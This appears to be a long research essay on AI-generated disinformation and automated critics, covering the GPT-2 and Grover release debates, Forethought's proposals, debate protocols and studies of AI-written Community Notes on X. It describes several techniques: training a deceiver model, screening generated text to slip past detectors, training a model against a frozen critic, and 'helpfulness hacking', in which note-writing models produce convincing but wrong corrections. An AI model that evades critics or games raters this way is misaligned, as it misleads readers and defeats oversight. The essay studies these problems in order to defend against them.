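In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers defended the model's release. Training the largest version had taken two weeks and about $25,000 of computing, plus $10,000 to collect the data, so a serious propagandist could probably afford to train something bigger. Zellers argued that secrecy would barely slow such a propagandist but would stop researchers from studying the attack and from using Grover as a detector. Zellers also thought Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage, because long articles give readers and detectors more chances to notice mistakes, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message.

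The team published the code and the smaller versions, and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that had applied for it. Zellers was not satisfied with this, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules on its own. The next group with a dangerous model might choose very different ones. Zellers wanted the research community to agree on common rules, perhaps with reviewers voting on whether to release a model's weights.

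The cost argument also counts against release, because if a propagandist can find $35,000, so can a large platform. Withholding the weights would have deprived well-funded defenders of little, though university researchers would have lost more. The claim that defenders needed the generator itself also looks weaker after the RoBERTa result, although nobody could have been sure of that when Grover came out. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helps defenders, but pointed out that it also enables misuse and that detectors are fallible. For example, when they retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simple detector that had not seen the new text dropped to 76 percent.

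### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI had taken a more cautious approach with GPT-2. It announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI used the delay to study the risks, arranging for four outside institutions to research the model while its own staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation. The staff found some talk of misuse but no clear sign that anyone was carrying it out, and the people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. They could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers at Cornell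 found that people rated hand-picked articles from the two largest versions about as credible as real New York Times articles. The largest was only slightly better than the next one down, so releasing it would add fairly little.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have seen little misuse whether the precautions had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. The delay did give researchers time to build detectors, but it also depended on other people's restraint. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, partly to show how easily others could reproduce it. A student in Munich had also planned to publish one but decided against it after talking to researchers.

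Access limits can also fail outright. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version that ran only on the company's servers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### When publication helps the attacker

The arguments for openness came largely from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the company responsible. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that this custom suits AI. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, but AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals have already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Readers' trust in well-argued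 articles would be just as hard to change.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Those who gain most can apply the research but could not have discovered it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled groups, and trained weights are most useful to those who cannot pay for training. Defenders benefit if they did not already have the knowledge, a good defence exists, and enough people will adopt it. Large platforms employ many AI researchers, so they may be the most likely to make the discovery without help.

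Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that publishing a paper makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since every group could use the same excuse until everything was public.

They are also wary of relying on detection. When the Grover team screened Grover's articles with its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could then train on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same screening. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as one reason not to make detectors freely available. OpenAI published its RoBERTa detector while acknowledging that it could help people evade detection.

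Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny of labs. Their framework has no measurements, so a lab would have to estimate each factor for its own model.

### What to do with a deceiver model

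Publishing everything would let other researchers check how well a critic withstands the deceiver and train better critics. This seems fine for a model that can only produce false reasoning about school mathematics. Releasing a deceiver trained on medicine or politics is riskier, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A government agency could probably train its own, so the main beneficiaries might be small firms that sell influence campaigns, which have the skill to run such a model but might struggle to reproduce the training.

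Publishing only the critic, much as Davidson's proposal recommended, looks safer but would still let a propagandist freeze the critic and train a new model to get past it, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they tested their verifiers. Running the critic as an online service would make this harder, since the operator could limit requests and might notice someone submitting slight variations of one article. But a newspaper would then have to send its unpublished drafts to an outside company, and independent researchers could not examine how the critic works.

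A tool for checking texts can also cause harm. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given only the text, could name the writers of 55 percent of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference. A government could use the same ability to identify anonymous dissidents. Criticizing false claims doesn't require identifying who wrote them, so developers of an automated critic could at least leave this function out.

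Sharing the deceiver with vetted researchers would allow outside testing without putting the weights online. It would be slow, as Zellers found, and Solaiman and colleagues note that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. The lab could reduce the risk by sharing samples of false reasoning, with the errors marked, instead of the model. Yao and colleagues give their false news stories only to researchers who ask, partly to keep the stories out of future models' training data. A fixed set of samples would be much less useful to a propagandist than the model because it can't be used to generate articles about new events. The samples would also go out of date, and Grover's detector did badly when it had few examples from the generator it was tested against.

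Deleting the deceiver would prevent the theft of that copy, but others could still repeat the training if the lab had published the method. Outsiders could also no longer test the critic against the original. If one network plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, as in OpenAI's experiment, deleting it would mean losing the helpful prover too.

For a deceiver that can write about public controversies, the most sensible course is probably to let a few vetted groups test it, publish labelled samples and then delete the weights, while offering the critic as an online service. This gives up some openness, and it works only if defenders can get most of what they need from samples. The GPT-2 experience suggests they can when the task is to recognise machine-written text. For false reasoning, it depends on whether a critic trained on planted errors can also find real ones.

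## What is the case for a general critic of online claims?

Refuting a false claim usually takes more work than making one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet. Anyone can tell people to eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for them would take years. Checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing the essay.

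An automated critic might change this balance. If a machine can do most of the refuting, each refutation takes much less effort, and everyone who sees the claim later can use the same one. Politicians, pundits and newspapers also gain more from being honest if the public reliably finds out who has misled it.

The fullest statement of this argument is Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes five tools that could make it easier to tell what is trustworthy. Three would criticise what people read and hear in public. The other two would test AI models for honesty and trace claims to their original evidence.

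### Notes, highlights and track records

On Community Notes, X users write context for posts. X shows a note when raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and AI programs have begun writing notes too. Forethought would like notes like these across the whole internet. A browser would show a small card beside a questionable claim, with evidence, caveats and a link to a longer report. In Forethought's mock-up, an article blames data centres for a water crisis, and the card explains that agriculture contaminated the water.

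On X, a note appears only after people rate it. Forethought proposes having an AI classifier predict whether a large consensus of readers will find a note helpful, so that the note can appear sooner. Readers' actual ratings would then check the predictions. This partly makes up for the lack of an answer key, because the system can learn from readers' reactions. But readers can agree on something false. And if half of a site's readers reject any correction of a popular falsehood, an accurate note about it will never appear.

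Notes address fairly serious falsehoods, while rhetoric highlighting would pick up smaller faults, such as insinuation, selective quotation, buried assumptions and citations that do not support the text. The tool would underline a sentence and explain the problem in one line. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. It might catch some of what ordinary fact-checking misses, such as the mostly accurate but misleading conversations in the conspiracy experiments. Forethought also wants it to flag emotionally loaded language, which is riskier because people often use emotional language about true things.

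Reliability tracking would judge speakers instead of texts. The system would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare the claims with primary sources and the predictions with later events, and check whether the person kept the promises. Readers would see a score for each type of statement and a warning about people with bad records. Forethought suggests scoring vague statements by averaging over their plausible meanings. The system would also track who deletes old statements, since people could otherwise improve their scores by removing their mistakes.

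### From a post to a note

These tools share most of their steps. Suppose a post reads "Burglaries doubled after the council switched off the street lights." The system first extracts the stated claims that burglaries doubled and that the council switched off the lights, along with the unstated claim that the darkness caused the burglaries. It then retrieves evidence, perhaps police figures and council records. When it compares the claims with the evidence, it finds that burglaries rose from 10 to 20 in one month but fell slightly over the year. It writes a note that gives both figures and links to them. Finally, it decides whether to show the note, based on how serious the fault is, how clear the objection is and whether it has already flagged the same thing on that page.

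A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. If the system misses the unstated claim about darkness, it will find nothing wrong with a similar post whose figures are right. If each of the first four steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, all four succeed only 81 percent of the time.

The writing step can also introduce new errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test from October 2026 in which models summarised documents they were given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries. *GauntletScore* tries to make checking more reliable by splitting each claim into parts and having more than one independent checker assess each part, but the extra checks cost more.

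### What a check costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Forethought guesses that checking a typical post would take about 1,000 tokens of model output, including the reasoning about whether the post needs a note. With a good model, this would cost $0.01 to $0.10. If the post has 10,000 readers, that is at most $0.00001 per reader, or a thousandth of a cent.

Checking everything one person reads costs far more. Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and that the tool makes five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each. That comes to 3 million tokens for each hour of reading, which Forethought estimates would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

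Both estimates remain fairly accurate at current prices. Companies charge less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models available. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists $1 and $5 for an older, smaller model.

| Task | Forethought's estimate | Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5.2 |
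| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One post (1,000 output tokens) | $0.01 to $0.10 | $0.005 | $0.04 |
| One hour's reading (3 million tokens) | At least $1 | $3 to $15 | $24 to $120 |

The lower price for an hour's reading assumes that all the tokens are input, and the higher price assumes that they are all output. Specialised models can be much cheaper. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for checking comments in peer reviews, uses a scoring model that costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so 3 million would cost about 13 cents. But with only a score, the tool could underline a sentence but not explain why. *PremiseCheck* also needs a general model to break each comment into parts, and the whole system costs about half as much as asking GPT-5.5 for a single overall judgement.

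Checking what someone reads privately is expensive mainly because one person pays for the whole check. Checking a page takes 100,000 tokens, which cost at most $4 with Fable 5.2. If 10,000 people read the same annotated page, the cost is at most 0.04 cents each. Sharing the cost works for newspapers and popular posts, but not for emails, private messages or a chatbot's answers, which usually have only one reader.

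Forethought counted only tokens, but running a critic also means paying for web searches. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of writing false articles with AI and estimated the cost of checking them with an AI agent. Searches cost 2.5 cents each and made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, while checking it cost an estimated 20 cents or more. Simpler systems cost less. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a cost of about one cent per claim, compared with three cents for GPT-4o with web search.

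Twenty cents is still a trivial amount to spend checking an article with 10,000 readers. But a propagandist could generate 100,000 articles for about $100, and checking them all would cost more than $20,000. Defenders could check only the widely read articles, but they would then miss the many little-read versions of one claim that worried Augenstein and colleagues. With 100 readers each, the 100,000 articles would reach up to ten million people.

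The critic would therefore have to recognise that the versions make the same claim. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact already does something like this with software that finds repetitions of claims its staff have checked, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. But an idea can be expressed in so many ways that even people find it hard to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. So the savings from reusing a check depend a lot on how well the software matches claims.

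### Is a flaw easier to find than to hide?

A propagandist only needs an argument that looks correct, which is often much easier to write than one that is correct. People who work on AI often say that checking is easier than generating, as with a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but which anyone can quickly check. The sudoku is a poor guide to disinformation, though, because its solver has to produce a correct answer.

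Confirming a flaw can also be easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program written by AI. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. A general critic would divide the work in the same way. If a propagandist hid an error in one of 200 sentences, the critic would have to search them all, but the reader would have to judge only one objection.

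Some evidence suggests that hearing the other side helps people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life. In the main experiment, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when people could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

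This supports showing an objection next to a claim instead of leaving the claim unopposed. But the result is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. Debate also did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. If developers let one model decide whether another model's objection is good enough to publish, readers of the notes may not get the full benefit.

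Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. A database of previously checked claims works like an answer key for old falsehoods, but it cannot cover a claim about something that happened this morning.

Claims also differ in why they are hard to check. A reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks much sooner if they are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of work. An online example might be a claim that takes a day of reading court records to check. A critic that reduced that work would help a great deal. It would help less with a claim that immigration has made a country worse, because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

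### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Sometimes a critic can tell that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people argued opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The experiments were meant to show how debates between AI systems might work.

A quick mathematical test shows that 8,633 is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater might insist that it is prime and make three claims: it has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. (If a number this size isn't prime, it must have a factor below 93.) The third claim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

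A computer would find that error immediately. But if the number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, no one knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater can then divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but neither can say which. Even if a judge could check individual claims, 50 chosen at random would include the false one only 5 percent of the time.

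Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one, with steps that looked much like those of an honest argument. The honest arguments were also long and could fail because of a single bad step. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about one small point. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37 percent chance of being right.

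A 300-page statistical report alleging election fraud could also contain hundreds of reasonable adjustments and one that is badly wrong. Most online content is much shorter. A critic can check every sentence of a post or news article, as Forethought assumes in its estimate for private reading, so such an error is a problem mainly in long technical documents. Those are also the documents most likely to impress journalists and officials.

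A critic might also refute the conclusion without finding the error. The quick test shows that 8,633 is not prime, regardless of the three claims, and a recount can show who won an election. But the dishonest side can likewise claim that the critic's evidence must contain a mistake somewhere. Readers who can't follow either argument then have to decide whom to trust.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover breaks an argument into smaller claims, and an estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns points in proportion to the error.

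Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover then splits that claim into ten more and hides another flaw, the next estimate is wrong by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that even it can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with the prover on average, using a comparable amount of computation.

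But an estimator can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. Honest provers are sure to win only if they can find a stable argument, one that survives small doubts about its parts. In a ρ-stable argument, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If critics discredit two of the eight at random, each has a one-in-four chance of being discredited, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. With 800 studies out of 1,200, ρ is still 4. In an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. A one-in-1,000 chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, as in the example of the factors.

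These rules reject an unstable argument whether or not it is true. A public critic that followed them would have to call some correct arguments unproven, which seems acceptable as long as it doesn't call them false. The result is mathematical, and three of the authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The result also assumes that the debate can end in small questions that people judge correctly, which is often untrue of political disputes.

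### Would liars stop?

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people are willing to say. In what it calls a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is honest, people look into suspected lies, and people usually do best by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that liars face little penalty, so more people lie. Easy and reliable checking might move a society from low honesty to high honesty.

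Whether a critic makes honesty the better strategy depends on how often it flags honest statements as well as on how many lies it catches. Suppose a misleading statement gains a politician 10 votes and a public correction loses 30. If the critic catches 40 percent of misleading statements and never flags honest ones, a lie loses 12 votes to corrections on average, so honesty is the better strategy. But if it also flags 10 percent of honest statements, an honest statement loses 3 votes on average. A lie then loses only 9 more votes to corrections than an honest statement does, which is less than the 10 it gains, so lying is the better strategy again.

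People with a reputation to protect sometimes respond to this pressure. When Full Fact's software found members of parliament repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, the charity contacted them and asked for corrections. Anonymous accounts have much less to lose, and the owner of a fake news site can open another. A critic would therefore deter the politicians and newspapers that repeat covert disinformation more than it would deter the sources, though that could still deprive a campaign of much of its audience.

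### Adoption and trust

Forethought thinks the social problems will be harder than the technical ones. A critic does the most good when many people use it, but most people won't look for one. Someone might sell it as protection against manipulation, much as companies sell antivirus software. Platforms and browsers could also build it in, as X did with Community Notes. Otherwise, journalists and other experts could use it on everyone's behalf. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data.

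Trust is hard to earn because unreliable speakers have a reason to attack any tool that gives them a bad score, or to set up a friendlier rival, and they might also sue. Forethought's answer to both problems is to be open about how the tool reaches its ratings, so that outsiders can audit the method and perhaps individual assessments. This would help a newspaper or a court more than an ordinary reader, who is unlikely to read an audit. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) describes how some governments have already taken over fact-checking for their own ends, so readers have good reason to ask who runs a critic.

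Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI does most of the work of building these tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong one quickly. At present, building a good misinformation tracker takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. Automation could remove that advantage, because computing power is available to irresponsible groups too.

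This makes Forethought more worried about "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool keeps recommending itself. Either a mediocre or a dishonest early product could cause this. Forethought still wants responsible groups to start soon, because some tool will be first whatever they do. Groups that can't afford to build a critic could test other people's critics and publish the results.

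The other main danger is that a tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing, including its developers. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment. It could happen wherever developers lack a reliable way to tell good answers from persuasive ones. Having a second AI judge the first leaves the same problem with the judge, whose errors might grow as later systems learn from it.

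Forethought suggests looking for forms of self-play that would lead towards the truth as developers add computing power. In self-play, models improve by competing with one another. The contest between a deceiver and a critic is one candidate, but so far it has relied on an answer key. Forethought says it does not yet have a clear picture of what could replace the answer key on questions that lack one.

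## How well do automated critics do on real claims?

X already runs something close to Forethought's system of notes. AI programs have written Community Notes there since September 2025. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software, so outsiders can study hundreds of thousands of attempts to correct real posts. The main weakness of this evidence is that raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a note rated helpful can still be wrong.

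### How X decides which notes to show

Users rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With a simple majority vote, a large political faction could promote the notes it liked and bury the rest. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, which predicts each one from four terms:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

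The model infers the viewpoints, which are positive or negative numbers, from who has agreed with whom, and they match left and right fairly closely. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term accounts for the pattern and the note's helpfulness score stays low. Under this method, which X calls a bridging algorithm, the score rises when people on both sides rate the note better than they usually rate notes.

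*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The model also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, as if the note had already received about nine ratings of no helpfulness. A note's k ratings must therefore exceed the predictions of the model's other terms by an average of at least 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), which is 0.76 with ten ratings but only 0.44 with a hundred. This pull towards zero makes it harder for a few friends to get a bad note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

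X shows about 9 percent of notes. They appear on average 26 hours after the post went up, when most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte rebuilt the scoring model and examined the notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no more ratings after their first day.

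Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X's system had not, and raters graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. The rule missed about a quarter of the notes X published, and for notes that both published, it was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

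### Machines write, people rate

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe a plan for adding AI to Community Notes. People and language models submit notes to one pool, and only people rate them. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, think that readers trust a note because of who approved it, regardless of who wrote it. They expect models to be faster and to cover more posts, and people to be better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at predicting how readers will react to a post.

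Li and colleagues also suggest training models on the ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, and the draft's predicted helpfulness score would be the reward. This removes the need for an answer key, which is convenient for politics but also dangerous, because a model could learn to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". The prover-verifier game also rewards convincing solutions, but it uses an answer key to identify which of them are false.

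Li and colleagues also warn that human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one bland style, and the number of machine-written notes might overwhelm raters. They suggest helping raters by having one AI argue against a note while another defends it, and by reusing approved notes on similar posts.

X announced the scheme in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the scheme, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must pass three tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must be free of abuse. Enough of them must also score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without giving an opinion, but none of the three tests measures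 whether the notes are true.

After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that X showed minus the share that raters rejected. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 19 were still publishing.

### The record so far

Three studies have compared AI notes with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same set of posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on notes that people and AI write together, but also gives figures for each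 alone.

| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The AI writers have an advantage in Purnell's comparison because they can choose only from posts that users have already questioned, while people write notes on anything. Also, about 18 percent of the human notes defended a post as not misleading, and X never shows such notes. Leaving them out would raise the human figure to about 11 percent, still well below the AI writers' 18 percent. These notes also affect Purnell's finding that raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes that reached a verdict, compared with 68.5 percent of the human ones, because they can be rejected but never approved.

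Li and Bakker's comparison, by contrast, is unfair to the AI notes. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first 66 percent of the time, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54 percent of the remaining cases.

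Raters liked the AI notes slightly more than the human ones. The difference was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, probably because Li and Bakker's system had no special tools for detecting fake images. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones and that quality depended heavily on the developer.

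AI's share of the notes has grown quickly. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent by itself while using only 22 percent of the raters' effort. Miller and colleagues report that X now shows 86 percent more notes a day than it did before AI writers joined. The extra notes are mostly on posts that people had not written notes for, but if the Community Writer had a consistent slant or blind spot, it would affect about half of the corrections that users see.

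Adding people to the writing stage has worked badly so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and revises after users suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but that X showed only 1.8 percent of them. Half of the notes had five or fewer raters, and a note effectively needs ten to be shown.

### Faster writing, slow approval

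A model can draft a note in minutes, but there are delays before it starts and after it finishes. X sends posts to AI writers through feeds, and includes a post only after users have shown some doubt about it. In June 2026, the median post was already three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest, which requires the most requests from users.

Approval then takes hours more. Purnell found a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60 percent of the time. An earlier note can help, because reposts of a misleading post fall by 46 percent once a note is attached, according to a study that Miller and colleagues cite. But writing notes faster cannot help much while rating them remains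 the slowest step.

### Corrections nobody needed

In Purnell's data, the most common reason raters gave for marking an AI note as unhelpful was that the post did not need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6 percent of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another established that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's writer had the same weakness with satire and personal opinions.

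Factual mistakes seem about as common in AI notes as in human ones, judging by the ratings. In Purnell's data, raters marked the note incorrect in roughly 10 percent of all ratings on AI notes, compared with 11 percent for human notes. Raters can be wrong, and some will call a note incorrect because they dislike it.

Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97 percent of human-written notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. None of the three comparisons had experts check whether the AI notes that X showed were true, so they can't show whether helpfulness hacking is happening. The question has become more pressing because the Community Writer includes a version of Grok, X's AI model, that its developers trained on what people had previously found helpful.

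### What professional fact-checkers think

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from member organisations of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The fact-checkers liked its coverage of small and local claims, and some watch it to learn which rumours are spreading. They complained that notes arrive too late, especially on divisive subjects, and that nobody knows who writes or rates them.

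Most had no objection to AI itself. They already use it to transcribe interviews, summarise documents and find claims that someone has already checked. They thought AI note writers could produce more notes, faster, but worried about invented sources, bias and mistakes written in fluent prose. One pointed out that companies build these systems in one part of the world and people use them everywhere, so a system may misread a claim whose meaning depends on local politics or language. Another, in Southeast Asia, rarely saw Community Notes on X.

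They therefore want AI and volunteers to complement professional work without replacing it. Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort incoming posts and help with drafting, volunteers handle the simpler claims, and professionals investigate the complicated or dangerous ones.

The sources that AI writers cite suggest fact-checkers have a point when they say they are still needed, even though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9 percent, while human writers cited them in 1.6 and 0.7 percent. A model that searches the web for evidence depends on somebody having gathered it. If platforms stop paying for professional checks and fact-checking organisations shrink, the AI notes will probably get worse.

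### "Is this true?"

Many X users skip the notes and instead reply to a post with a question for the chatbot Grok, which usually answers in public within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Renault and colleagues, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's verdict 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. An earlier version of the study found a wider gap, with agreement of 54.5 percent for Grok, 57.7 percent for Perplexity and 64.0 percent among the professionals.

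These figures look poor for everyone, and they show how much the choice of claims matters. A grade-school maths problem has one answer, but three professionals looking at the same post often disagree about how misleading it is, so no critic could always agree with all of them. Similar rates of disagreement don't make Grok as good as a fact-checker, because the reasons can be very different. One judge might be strict about missing context while another gets the facts wrong.

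Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. They had Perplexity rate a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. The two models agreed less often on partial truths. Of the posts that Grok had rated mixed, Perplexity rated 100 of the 167 it could resolve as accurate. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person who has investigated the claim, since both models may rely on the same bad web page.

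Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Many of these answers therefore give a skeptical reader little more than a verifier's score would. By contrast, all the AI notes in Purnell's study included a link.

Grok does cover many more posts than notes do. X showed a note on only 3.3 percent of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts that users take to Grok and those that get notes. Grok can also tell a doubtful reader that a post is accurate, whereas X could not display any of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote in defence of posts in Wack and Warren's data.

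Chatbots have done worst on breaking news, when there is little reliable reporting to find. DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, found Grok's answers about the Israel-Iran war inaccurate and contradictory, according to Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025). A month earlier, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, people who turned to chatbots to check rumours met more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). These failures involved models now well over a year old, but newer models face a harder job. In the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, manipulated content was far more plentiful and travelled further than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

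Web searches can also mislead a model, as irrelevant results did in tests by Yao and colleagues. In wartime, the first results may well repeat the rumour the model is checking.

Divisive subjects are difficult for a different reason. In Purnell's data, X showed 22 percent of the AI notes about celebrities and entertainment, but only 16 percent of those about politics and 13 percent of those about war. AI writers still did better than people on both politics and war. The lower rates could mean that the notes were worse or that the two sides would not approve the same note, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

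### Do readers end up better informed?

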